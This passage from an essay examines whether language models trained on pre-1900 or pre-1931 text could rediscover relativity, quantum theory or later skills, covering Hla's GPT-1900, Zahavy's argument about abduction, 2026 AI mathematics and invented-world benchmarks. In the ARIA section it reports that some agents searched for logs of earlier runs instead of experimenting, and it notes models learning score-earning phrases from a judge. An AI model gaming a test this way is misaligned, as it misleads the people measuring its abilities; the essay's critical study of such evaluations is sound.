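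The criterion of formal equivalence is also too weak for special relativity. A dataset of everything published before 1905 includes Lorentz's 1904 paper, whose equations are nearly the same as Einstein's. A system could repeat them, keep the aether, and still arguably pass. The committee could prevent this by also asking what the equations mean, for instance whether two observers can disagree about which of two events came first and both be right. People would then have to judge the answers, and the result would be less clear-cut than Benrimoh and colleagues hope.

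### How Hla trained the model

Machina Mirabilis began before this protocol existed and is a much smaller undertaking. Hla trained the model in four stages.

The first stage used about 22 billion tokens of text to produce GPT-1900, the 3.3-billion-parameter base model from the earlier comparisons. Hla then continued its training on 290 million tokens of old physics writing, which is 1.3 per cent as much text, but nearly all of it is relevant. In the third stage, the model learned how to answer questions by training on examples written by modern models.

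The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Hla publishes the models on Hugging Face under the name mhla, with a short description of each, called a model card. The card for one version, mhla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes problems that present evidence nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot objects, and radioactive decay, and require the model to work out why its physics fails. A modern language model judges the answers.

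The training method is called REINFORCE. In its usual form, it changes the parameters θ after each answer according to

Δθ ∝ (*r* − *b*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log P(answer | question),

where *r* is the judge's score and *b* is a typical score. The last factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that answer more probable. If the answer scores above *b*, the parameters move in that direction, and if it scores below, they move the other way.

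The finished model can handle 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words for the question and answer together. It can't request an experiment or keep notes, so it couldn't carry out a long derivation even if it produced the right idea.

### The photoelectric prompt

The prompt about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, is a good example of how Hla questioned the model. Brighter light frees more electrons but gives each one no more energy, and light below a certain frequency frees none, however bright it is. If light were simply a continuous wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy.

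In the prompt, Hla describes the observations, sets out the assumptions of classical physics, and asks which assumption has to fail. The expected answer is that light does not deliver its energy continuously.

Einstein's answer in 1905 was more specific. Light of frequency ν delivers its energy in units of *hν*, where *h* is the constant that Planck had introduced. One electron absorbs one unit and uses an amount *W* to escape from the metal, so the most energy it can have left is

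*K* = *hν* − *W*.

For sodium, *W* is about 2.3 electronvolts (a measure of energy used at this scale). Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 300 nanometres delivers 4.1 electronvolts in each unit of light, so electrons can leave with up to 1.8 electronvolts. Red light at 700 nanometres delivers only 1.8 electronvolts per unit, which is not enough to free an electron. Brighter red light has more units, but each still carries the same energy. The equation explains both observations and also predicts that a graph of *K* against frequency will be a straight line. Robert Millikan confirmed this in experiments published in 1916.

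### What the model answered

In one of its best answers, the model suggested that light comes in "disconnected parts". A similar answer, possibly the same one in translation, appears in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on Philip Ball's September 2026 feature in *Nature*. There, the model proposes that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of the light quantum, but it doesn't relate a pulse's energy to the light's frequency. Without that relation, it can't explain why dim ultraviolet light frees electrons when bright red light does not.

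Hla also gave the model the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. In it, a beam of light crosses a lift that is accelerating upwards in empty space. The floor rises while the light is crossing, so to someone inside, the beam seems to curve downwards. By the equivalence principle, the same must happen in a lift standing still under gravity, so gravity bends light. Einstein could not have got this idea from observing a real lift, because in one three metres wide on Earth, the beam would fall by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton.

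The model answered that gravity pulls on the medium of light. It correctly concluded that gravity affects light, but it used nineteenth-century physics to get there. The aether was supposed to carry light, so if gravity pulls on the aether, it makes sense for the light to move too. This explanation treats gravity as a force acting on a substance. An answer closer to general relativity would use the point of the lift thought experiment, that acceleration and gravity have the same effects.

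Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model failed in most cases. It could write plausible sentences about physics, but they usually imitated phrases from historical texts and didn't reflect an understanding of how the phenomena were related.

### Why the good answers are weak evidence

Isaac Newton had already proposed that light consists of small particles, and his theory was in the training data. His *Opticks*, published in English in 1704, ends with open questions that include whether rays of light are very small bodies and whether other bodies can bend them from a distance. A model could produce both answers above by recalling Newton. The phrase "disconnected parts" would be better evidence if the model had added something Newton did not have, such as the link between energy and frequency.

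A numerical prediction would also help when testing a model on gravity. If light consists of Newtonian particles, the Sun should bend a ray that grazes its edge by about 0.87 arcseconds, while general relativity gives 1.75. A model that predicts bending without giving an amount could be using either theory or neither.

The photoelectric prompt also makes it fairly easy to be right by accident. If a prompt lists four assumptions, a model that picks one at random will be right a quarter of the time. Irrelevant assumptions easily derailed Hla's model. Someone who understood the problem would have set them aside, which suggests that the model's answers depended more on the wording of the list than on the physics.

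The number of attempts matters as well. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same question. If only 2 per cent of its answers looked like the light quantum, the chance of finding at least one among 100 answers would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

The best answer therefore shows what the model can occasionally write, but a measure of its ability would have to include the other 99. The model card for *Contradiction RL v6* lists a physics score of 0.58 without a scale. This score is somewhat too favourable because Hla chose the saved copy of the model that scored highest in the evaluation, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly lucky. According to the card, users may also have to adjust the temperature, which sets how random each choice of token is, to get good results.

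The judge is a more serious problem because its scores can reflect modern physics. Suppose that before reinforcement learning the model describes light as separate parcels in one answer out of a hundred. A judge trained on text about photons may give that answer a higher score, and training will then make such answers more common. After enough rounds, the model will often describe light as parcels, although its training text contained no modern sentences about light. This is temporal leakage through the training signal. How much it affected the results depends on how closely the training problems resembled the test questions. The model may also have learned to use phrases that earn high scores whether or not the argument makes sense.

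A judge could avoid leaking the answer by scoring only whether an explanation fits the observations in the prompt. This is hard to arrange when the judge is a modern model, because its training data includes which explanation turned out to be right, and it is hard to keep that from affecting the scores.

### Later text in the training data

Old books often contain text added later, and one book in Hla's corpus had a foreword that named Einstein. Such a foreword may not mention light quanta, or it may explain exactly how Einstein changed the physics in the rest of the book. In a physics collection of only 290 million tokens, a single good explanation could affect what the model learns, especially if the developer trains on the collection several times.

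The standard base model, which was trained on 22 billion tokens, also "includes some post-1900 data", according to the card for mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, part of a separate line of models that Hla trained. The card doesn't give the amount. If it were one token in a thousand, that would be 22 million tokens, or about 200 books. The card for *Contradiction RL v6* describes its base as 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, so anyone who read only that card would think the training data contained nothing later.

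For the separate line, Hla started from a base model trained only on pre-1900 text, removed anachronisms from the physics collection, and trained the model on the cleaned collection for five passes. Researchers could compare the two lines by giving both the same further training, asking each the photoelectric question a few hundred times, and counting the answers that mention separate units of light. If such answers were much rarer in the cleaner line, later text would probably explain them in the other line. If they were equally common, that explanation would be less likely, but Newton and the judge would remain possible causes.

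Hla does not claim that the model rediscovered quantum theory or relativity, and describes its answers as glimpses of something like intuition from a model too small to reason properly. That caution seems right, and even "intuition" may be generous for answers that could be due to Newton's ideas or to the judge.

### How much the prompt supplied

Even without these problems, the model had a much easier task than Planck or Einstein. The photoelectric prompt lists the relevant facts together and states that they conflict with the physics the model learned, whereas physicists took years to gather those facts and recognize the conflict.

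Some of the relevant facts were also discovered after the cutoff. Hertz noticed the photoelectric effect in 1887, but only in 1902 did Philipp Lenard show that brighter light does not give the electrons more energy. A tester has to supply this result to a model with a 1900 cutoff, because without it there is no puzzle. Benrimoh and colleagues' protocol would allow this, since physicists in 1900 could have done the experiment, but the system would have to request it first. To do so, it would need to have already hypothesized that brighter light might not give the electrons more energy.

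Einstein didn't start from the photoelectric effect either. The 1905 paper begins with the properties of radiation in a closed space. For a gas of *n* independent particles, the chance of finding all of them by accident in a fraction *f* of the space is *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. Einstein found that for high-frequency radiation with energy *E*, the corresponding chance is

*f*<sup>*E*/*hν*</sup>.

The two expressions match if the radiation behaves like *E*/*hν* separate particles, each with energy *hν*. Einstein then looked for effects that this idea might explain, and he discussed the photoelectric effect near the end of the paper. Hla's prompt begins with the photoelectric effect, so the model didn't have to find the connection.

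Planck came to the quantum by studying the radiation that hot objects give off. He had worked on this for years and thought he had derived a law for it, but new measurements in the autumn of 1900 showed that the law failed at long wavelengths. In October he found a formula that fitted all the data, and he then spent about two months trying to explain why it worked.

He found one by supposing that the tiny oscillators in the walls of a hot cavity can hold energy only in whole units of size ε. In modern notation, an oscillator at temperature *T* then has an average energy of

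ε ÷ (e^(ε/*kT*) − 1),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If the units are very small, this is close to *kT*, the classical value. If ε is ten times *kT*, the average falls to less than a thousandth of *kT*, because an oscillator rarely gets enough energy for even one unit. Planck's formula comes out if ε = *hν*, so that oscillators with higher frequencies need larger units. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes this as an assumption with no place in classical mechanics. To make it work, Planck also had to adopt Boltzmann's statistical approach, which he had resisted for years.

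| Part of the work | What Planck and Einstein did | In Hla's photoelectric prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Planck chose heat radiation, and Einstein a conflict between two ways of describing matter and light | supplied |
| Finding the relevant facts | searched a large literature, much of it irrelevant | supplied |
| Suspecting the accepted theory | Planck did so reluctantly, after his own law had failed | supplied |
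| Listing the assumptions that might be wrong | had no list | supplied |
| Picking the wrong assumption | did this themselves | left to the model |
| Finding a replacement | energy in units of *hν* | left to the model |
| Deriving something to measure | the radiation formula, and the energy of the freed electrons | left to the model |

The model's best answers identify an assumption and begin to suggest a replacement, but only vaguely. The lift prompt supplies even more of the discovery, because it describes the scene that illustrates the realisation behind the equivalence principle. Einstein later called that realisation the happiest thought of his life.

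Testers have to give the model some help. A small model asked only "What is wrong with physics?" would probably write about something else, and Einstein himself learned of problems from colleagues, teachers and journals. To find out how much the help matters, testers could start with Hla's full prompt, then remove the list of assumptions, then remove the statement that something must be wrong, and finally mix the important observations with ordinary ones. If the model mentions units of light only when it has the full prompt, most of the discovery came from the prompt.

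### Later attempts

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a vintage model's rediscovery of relativity or quantum theory, or a complete run of Benrimoh and colleagues' protocol. Zhang Jiaxin's article, following *Nature*, concludes that AI is still a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's. Its other example is Talkie, which Levine and colleagues hoped to use to predict later scientific results. Talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, which the article attributes to later text leaking into its training data. A correct answer about physics after 1930 could also come from such leaks.

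Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, which would be better suited to testing special relativity. It has the same number of parameters as GPT-1900 but a 1905 cutoff and about 40 billion tokens of training text. Its model card describes it as familiar with Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not with special relativity or the photon. It could be given the photoelectric test with less help, because Lenard's results came out before its cutoff. Before a test on special relativity, someone would have to check its corpus for leaked later text, such as another foreword about Einstein. To pass, the model would have to do more than repeat Lorentz's equations.

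The failures so far are weak evidence of what a better model could do. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions in Luo and colleagues' comparison, so it could not be expected to reinvent quantum theory. A much larger model trained on clean text in English, German and French would be a fairer test of Hassabis's idea. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, expects even that model to fail, because Einstein had too few observations to infer general relativity as a pattern in them.

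## Whether language models can form new theories

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models, vintage or not, can find patterns and work out consequences. But general relativity required a different kind of step, which Zahavy thinks models trained on text can't make.

### Zahavy's argument

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference and illustrated them with a bag of beans.

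| Inference | Known | Concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from it | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans came from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans came from this bag |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Zahavy also counts it as abduction when someone invents a new rule to explain a surprising result. The argument then goes as follows:

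1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because the data gave almost no sign that Newton's theory was wrong.
2. Deduction could not have produced it either. Deduction starts from axioms, and general relativity needed new ones.
3. Einstein must therefore have reached the axioms by abduction, which Einstein described as a jump from experience.
4. Einstein jumped by imagining physical sensations, such as those of a person falling from a roof. A model trained on text has no such sensations, so it can't jump.

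Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

Abduction, broadly defined, includes reasoning from a known rule, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Language models do this routinely, so the argument needs the narrower claim that they can't invent a new rule.

### Mercury and the equivalence principle

Newton's theory fitted the data extremely well when Einstein began working on gravity in 1907. Mercury travels through about 538 million arcseconds in a century, and over that time the theory misplaced the closest point of its orbit by 43 arcseconds. Some astronomers attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet called Vulcan. A program trained to reduce its average error would gain almost nothing by correcting a discrepancy this small.

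There were also easier ways to remove the discrepancy. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's law. If gravity weakens with distance as 1/*r*<sup>2+δ</sup>, a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians per revolution. Mercury's unexplained shift is 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, so δ need only be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The Moon's motion ruled this out within ten years. Still, the example supports Zahavy's suspicion that a program looking for a short description of the data would adjust Newton's theory and keep its account of space.

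But Zahavy goes too far in writing that there was no error signal. Einstein's 1915 paper on Mercury gave the astronomers' figure for the discrepancy as 45 arcseconds, plus or minus 5. That is tiny compared with the whole orbit, but nine times the uncertainty, so it was very unlikely to be chance. Einstein had already written to his friend Conrad Habicht in December 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain it.

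The equivalence principle had data behind it as well. An object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. In Newton's theory,

*m*<sub>inertial</sub> × acceleration = *m*<sub>gravitational</sub> × *g*,

so everything falls at the same rate only if the two masses are equal. Nothing in the theory requires this, but experiments had confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Zahavy treats that precision as a sign that Newton's theory was in good health. It was also an unexplained coincidence, and a program that prefers simpler theories would have a reason to replace two kinds of mass with one.

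Zahavy replies that people often recognise simplicity only afterwards. Einstein's theory became much more complicated before it became elegant, and a program that required an improvement at every step would have abandoned it. This is a good objection to such a program, but it is weaker against one that keeps many candidate theories and compares them later.

### Whether a search could replace the jump

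Deduction can't supply its own axioms, as Zahavy says, but a program could propose some, deduce what follows from them, and discard those that conflict with the data or with each other. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) suggests a system of this kind. Unlike ordinary proof software, which starts from fixed axioms, the system would revise its axioms whenever they led to a contradiction.

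A language model can propose a new theory. In the usual design, it gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of writing any sentence, including a statement of the equivalence principle. Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump therefore can't mean that they would never write the right words. But the chance might be far too small to matter in practice. If a model wrote each of two necessary principles once in a million attempts, independently, it would write both together once in a trillion attempts.

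The system would also have to recognise the right idea among the wrong ones. Shalyt and colleagues think this is the main bottleneck, because new ideas are easy to produce. Good physicists have a feeling for which ideas deserve years of work, but they rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn it from.

Much of Einstein's work does look like proposing and checking. In 1913 Grossmann found a mathematical expression very close to the one in the final theory, but he and Einstein rejected it because a mistaken assumption about weak, unchanging gravity led them to think it failed to give Newton's law. They published different equations, which predicted a shift of only 18 arcseconds for Mercury. In November 1915 Einstein submitted four papers in four weeks, correcting the theory as he went. Zahavy calls the work with Grossmann a search and compares it to what existing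 AI systems do.

The data available then were too thin to suggest Einstein's theory, but they could have guided such a search because they were good enough to favor his theory over a serious rival. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and gave Newton's law when gravity was weak. It predicted that the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun would shift by about 7 arcseconds a century, in the opposite direction to the shift astronomers had observed.

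The claim about physical sensation has the least support. Zahavy relies on Einstein's own account that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. That is useful evidence about Einstein, but it doesn't show that a program would need sensations to reach the same principle. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes letting models act inside a realistic simulated world, where they could cut the cable of a lift and see what happens, but nobody has shown that this would produce a new principle.

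### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Zahavy also cites an experiment in which a model made excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planets in 10 million solar systems. The model had the same design as a language model, but its tokens stood for positions in space. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

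The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*².

The researchers trained the model further on some examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the force in other cases. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the model's predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies, and got five different laws, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a check, they ran the same procedure on a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law all five times.

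The model probably wasn't using the strange formulas as laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule. But the experiment shows that a model can predict orbits very well without learning anything about force that it can apply elsewhere. Kepler similarly described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, though the prompt didn't label these numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. Their training data surely included Newton's law many times, but they still didn't identify it in the numbers.

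Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model began training with no information about which intervals were adjacent, and after 20 billion tokens it still had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training to make the model less sensitive to its own small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use.

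With 100 past positions, the model's internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. An approximation from Newtonian mechanics explains why two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (*F*/*m*) × (time step)²

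Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. A model that has only two positions must therefore compute the force, or something equivalent, to predict the next one. A model that has 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow it, which gave more accurate predictions in these experiments.

A transformer can learn to calculate forces from orbits, but Liu and colleagues supplied an important part of what Newton had to discover. They limited its memory to two positions because they already knew that Newton's mechanics needs only two. Training for accuracy alone would have favoured a longer memory. They also had to know what force was before they could look for it inside the model, which never wrote down a law.

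### The new mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced them.

In a unique game, each variable can take one of *k* values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, a program can find it easily by guessing one variable and following the links. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns games that can almost be satisfied. It states that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases:

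- some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints;
- no assignment satisfies more than a share δ.

NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of problems with no known efficient solution. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the problem would be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

Proofs in this area often replace each value with a long string of symbols, called a code, that a test can check by reading only a few symbols. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes text messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and builds it recursively, without using either of the two familiar codes she named. She also found the paper horribly written, but it has a formal version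 for the proof checker Lean.

The proof is strong evidence against the general claim that language models can only find patterns and draw conclusions. The new code does not follow from the statement of the conjecture, so the model had to propose the code before it could prove anything about it. That step is much closer to Zahavy's jump than to routine deduction.

Other results went against what experts believed. The AI's answer to the Unitary Synthesis Problem, a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, was the opposite of what most people in the field expected. Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had taken to be true, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In July, Shalyt and colleagues had argued that training pushes language models towards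 the consensus of a field. These results show that models can still reach conclusions that contradict that consensus.

But forming a physical theory is a different task. Khot had already stated the conjecture, so the model didn't have to find the problem, which Hassabis considered an important part of what Einstein did. The code was new but left the axioms of mathematics unchanged, whereas Einstein changed the basic assumptions of physics. Lean could also check the proof without an experiment. A physical theory has to be tested against observations, because it can be free of contradictions and still be false, as Nordström's was. Astronomers didn't measure the bending of starlight predicted by general relativity until 1919.

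Zahavy expects mathematics to need a jump too, but one based on abstract structures instead of physical experience. The new code may be an example of such a jump. If it is, the argument about physics has to depend on something specific to physics, such as the need for sensory experience or the difficulty of checking a theory.

AI has contributed new physics in 2026 as well, so far within existing theories:

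- In February, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) announced a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Many physicists had expected this interaction not to occur.
- The October announcement included a result on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of that force. OpenAI had not yet released the work, and it left open the famous "mass gap" problem, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026).
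- In November, OpenAI's *Science* page listed a candidate definition of the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice, a grid of points. GPT-6 Astra helped turn the idea into a detailed proof.

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into new solutions or capabilities (category A), new equations or laws (B), and new principles or mathematical frameworks (C). They list AI discoveries in A and B but put a question mark under C. The physics results above also seem to belong in A or B. It is too early to say whether the new code will lead to a framework, since Aaronson wrote the day after its release that no human seemed to have understood the proof yet.

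### Research problems with the answers removed

Researchers can also test modern models on recent discoveries with the answers removed. The AInstein study by Mishra and colleagues does this with 1,214 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, so most of the discoveries are far smaller than relativity. One language model rewrote each abstract as a problem without its solution. Another proposed a solution and revised it using its own criticism and that of a third model.

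The judge rated the answers of the best solver, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, as feasible and complete for 70 to 79 per cent of the problems, but they matched the published solution for at most 19 per cent. Mishra and colleagues take this gap as a sign of real problem-solving, but it can also arise when a model recalls a standard method that differs from the one in the paper. In one of their examples, the published solution used ideas from brain-like "spiking" networks, while both models suggested established statistical methods.

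Twenty researchers also compared AI and published solutions to newer problems without knowing which was which. They judged the AI solution the better answer to the problem in 73.5 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. But the researchers' agreement was only fair, and nobody built or tested the AI solutions. In the larger test the judge was a language model, and switching to a different judge raised the best solver's success rate from 74 to 84 per cent.

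The models often failed when a solution depended on an analogy with a distant field. For example, one paper presented a way to speed up AI agents by borrowing speculative execution from processor design, where a chip starts on a likely next step before it is clear that the step is needed. Both models instead suggested ordinary improvements such as storing earlier results. This matters for theory formation because new theories often connect things that people had studied separately. But the models were much weaker than the one behind the October proofs, so the result may already be out of date.

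Like Hla's photoelectric prompt, these problems also came ready-made, so solving them doesn't show that a model can find a research question.

### Worlds with invented laws

If a tester invents the laws of a simulated world, no model can have read about them. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, describes a test of this kind called the Albert Benchmark.

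The benchmark has five worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules, which differ from those on Earth. The AI system, called Albert, gets three to six simulated instruments. After an initial exploration, one language-model agent proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses what to test, and a third runs the experiment. They repeat this for up to 24 hours, then submit a theory. Other models count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains.

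| World | Rules found by GPT-5.5 | Rules found by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | all but one | all |
| Chemistry | 5 | 2 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 would have found at most 18 of the 25 rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. ARIA reports a large improvement over the previous six months, so newer models may do better.

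ARIA's scoring is generous. It runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run, which rewards luck. It also doesn't penalize wrong rules, so adding guesses to a theory can raise the score but not lower it. GPT and Gemini models also do the judging, although people checked many of the results.

Answers can leak to a model even when the laws are invented. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of earlier attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so ARIA now isolates the runs. It also keeps the details of the worlds secret to keep them out of training data. Outsiders therefore can't judge how unusual the rules are or whether they resemble known science more than intended.

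Albert mostly tests induction and the design of experiments. The agents can keep collecting data until a pattern appears, whereas Einstein had very little. The designers also had to write the rules as a computer program, probably using concepts they already had, so finding the rules may not require a new concept.

A test closer to Einstein's situation would give a model two contradictory laws that both fit almost every experiment it can run. The model would have to propose a theory that reconciles them. The tester would then score the theory's predictions for conditions the model was not allowed to explore, such as very strong gravity.

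Shalyt and colleagues also recommend invented worlds, partly as a control for research on real physics. If models learn to find simple theories in such worlds but still can't produce one for quantum gravity, the reason may be that the undiscovered theories of physics are too complex to find this way or too hard to test.

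## Learning skills and norms that came after the cutoff

Modern programming languages are as unfamiliar to a model trained on text from before 1931 as the rules of ARIA's invented worlds, but the languages already exist, so testers don't have to invent them. A tester can show a vintage model a few programs in Python, which first came out in 1991, and see whether it can write another. Testers could try the same with a moral or legal rule from after the cutoff, but it is much harder to decide which answers are right.

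### The Python test

Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, the 164 exercises that the Baidu model had reproduced from memory. Each exercise gives the first line of a function (a small program that takes an input and returns an output) and an English description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program tests the function on a few inputs.

The experiment compared a series of model pairs. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, but the vintage model was trained on text from before 1931 and the modern one on the web. Every prompt also included several randomly chosen Python functions as examples. These examples do not change a model's parameters, so a vintage model can learn about Python only from the prompt, while the modern models had also seen code in training.

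Each model had 100 attempts at every exercise, and its score is the share of exercises it got right at least once. This is a sensible choice for weak models, which might otherwise all score close to zero, but it means a model can earn credit for an exercise it nearly always gets wrong. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts on average has a 63 per cent chance of getting credit, and one that is right once in a thousand has a 10 per cent chance.

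The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with more training. All their correct programs were either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable.

Even writing the addition program takes a little more than copying. The model has to combine arithmetic from its training text with a form it gets from the examples, because arithmetic books from 1900 explain the plus sign but never put the word "return" in front of a sum.

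### Reversing a cipher

The most interesting success was on a cipher exercise. The prompt included a complete program for encoding a message, and the model had to write the program that decodes it.

The encoder moves each letter five places along the alphabet. If the letters have numbers from 0 for a to 25 for z, it replaces letter *x* with

*y* = (*x* + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The remainder takes the count back to a after z. So "hello" becomes "mjqqt", and the letter x, number 23, becomes 28 mod 26 = 2, which is c.

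Talkie's answer repeated the encoder's line with a minus sign in place of one plus sign:

*x* = (*y* − 5) mod 26.

For c this gives −3 mod 26, which is 23 in Python, so the letter is x again. The same works for every other letter. Talkie's edit worked partly by luck, because it depends on how Python handles negative numbers. In C, the remainder of −3 divided by 26 is −3, so the same edit would have turned c into the symbol ^.

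Levine and colleagues think the answer suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which undo each other. There is some support for this, since the line has three plus or minus signs and Talkie changed the right one. The prompt described the input as encoded and the output as decoded, so Talkie may well have connected decoding with shifting the letters back. But Julius Caesar used a cipher of this kind, and people had explained in print how to reverse it long before 1931, so the new part was finding the shift in an unfamiliar notation.

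Copying could also explain much of the models' success. Language models often repeat text from their prompts, and the encoder is only one character away from a correct decoder. Suppose a model has learned nothing about decoding, but in one attempt out of 20 it copies the encoder line and flips one of the three signs at random. Only one of those flips gives a correct decoder, and the other two give wrong letters or an error, so the model is right once in 60 attempts on average. Given 100 attempts, it would still have an 81 per cent chance of getting credit for at least one correct answer.

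A tester could separate these explanations without much work. Instead of making 100 attempts, they would read off the probabilities Talkie gives to minus and plus at the place that matters. They would then change the description so that the second program has to move the letters five places *further*, which makes plus the right sign. The useful number is

log₂(P(−) ÷ P(+)) for decoding, minus log₂(P(−) ÷ P(+)) for shifting further.

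If it is close to zero, Talkie was varying the line without regard to the description, but if it is clearly positive, the description affected the choice.

A harder pair of programs in HumanEval would also help. The encoder takes letters in groups of three and moves the first letter of each group to the end, so "abc" becomes "bca". Swapping a sign doesn't undo that. The decoder has to move the last letter of each group to the front, or run the encoder twice more to get back the original. Levine and colleagues don't say whether any vintage model solved this problem.

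The cipher result is small, but recall is a poor explanation for it. The known leaks in Talkie concern the politics of the 1930s and 1940s, and its training text seems unlikely to contain any Python. If a larger vintage model wrote a ten-line program unlike any of its examples, copying from those examples would also be a poor explanation.

### What to ask about a norm

A norm is a shared standard for how people should behave. Knowing the norms of one's own time, following a new norm on request, and working out that an existing norm ought to change are three different abilities, so a tester needs separate questions for each.

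Data privacy is a good example of a norm that came after the cutoff. In 1930, shops, banks and insurers kept customers' details on cards, but no country had a general data protection law. The German state of Hesse passed the first in 1970.

| Ability | Question for a 1930 model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| State a norm of the period | May a druggist tell an insurance company which customers buy insulin? | The answer matches independent evidence of what people thought in 1930 |
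| Apply a later norm given in the prompt | The same question, after a rule that a business may use a customer's details only for the purpose for which the customer gave them | The answer follows the rule, whatever the custom of 1930 was |
| Arrive at a later norm unaided | A company plans to buy the card files of every druggist, bank and shop in the country. What rules, if any, should it have to follow? | The model proposes a similar limit and gives a good reason for it |

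The right answer to the druggist question might be "no" even by the standards of 1930, since people already expected some discretion from druggists. To test whether a model is applying the rule, researchers should also give it the opposite rule, that a business may use the details as it likes, and check whether its answer changes.

The question about the card files has a different problem, which is that a model could recall some of the argument from Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 article on the right to privacy in the *Harvard Law Review*. Warren and Brandeis did not have the idea of limiting how a company uses facts that customers gave it willingly, so that is the idea to look for in the model's answer.

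### Does Talkie state the norms of 1930?

Psychologists can't survey people who died decades ago. In 2024, Michael Varnum and three co-authors suggested in the journal *PNAS* that language models trained on historical text might help. As Yakura and colleagues summarise the idea, such models could stand in for participants, and their answers might approximate those of populations researchers can no longer study. This only works if the models' answers resemble what those populations thought.

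Yakura and colleagues provide one of the few checks on this as a by-product of their experiment on the belief in moral decline. They needed moral questions that both Talkie and GPT-5.5 could answer, so they took 12 from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence. One began with a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household, and the model had to supply a judgment and a reason. Others were about contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and same-sex relations. They drew 25 answers per question from each model and gave preference to the side that model took most often.

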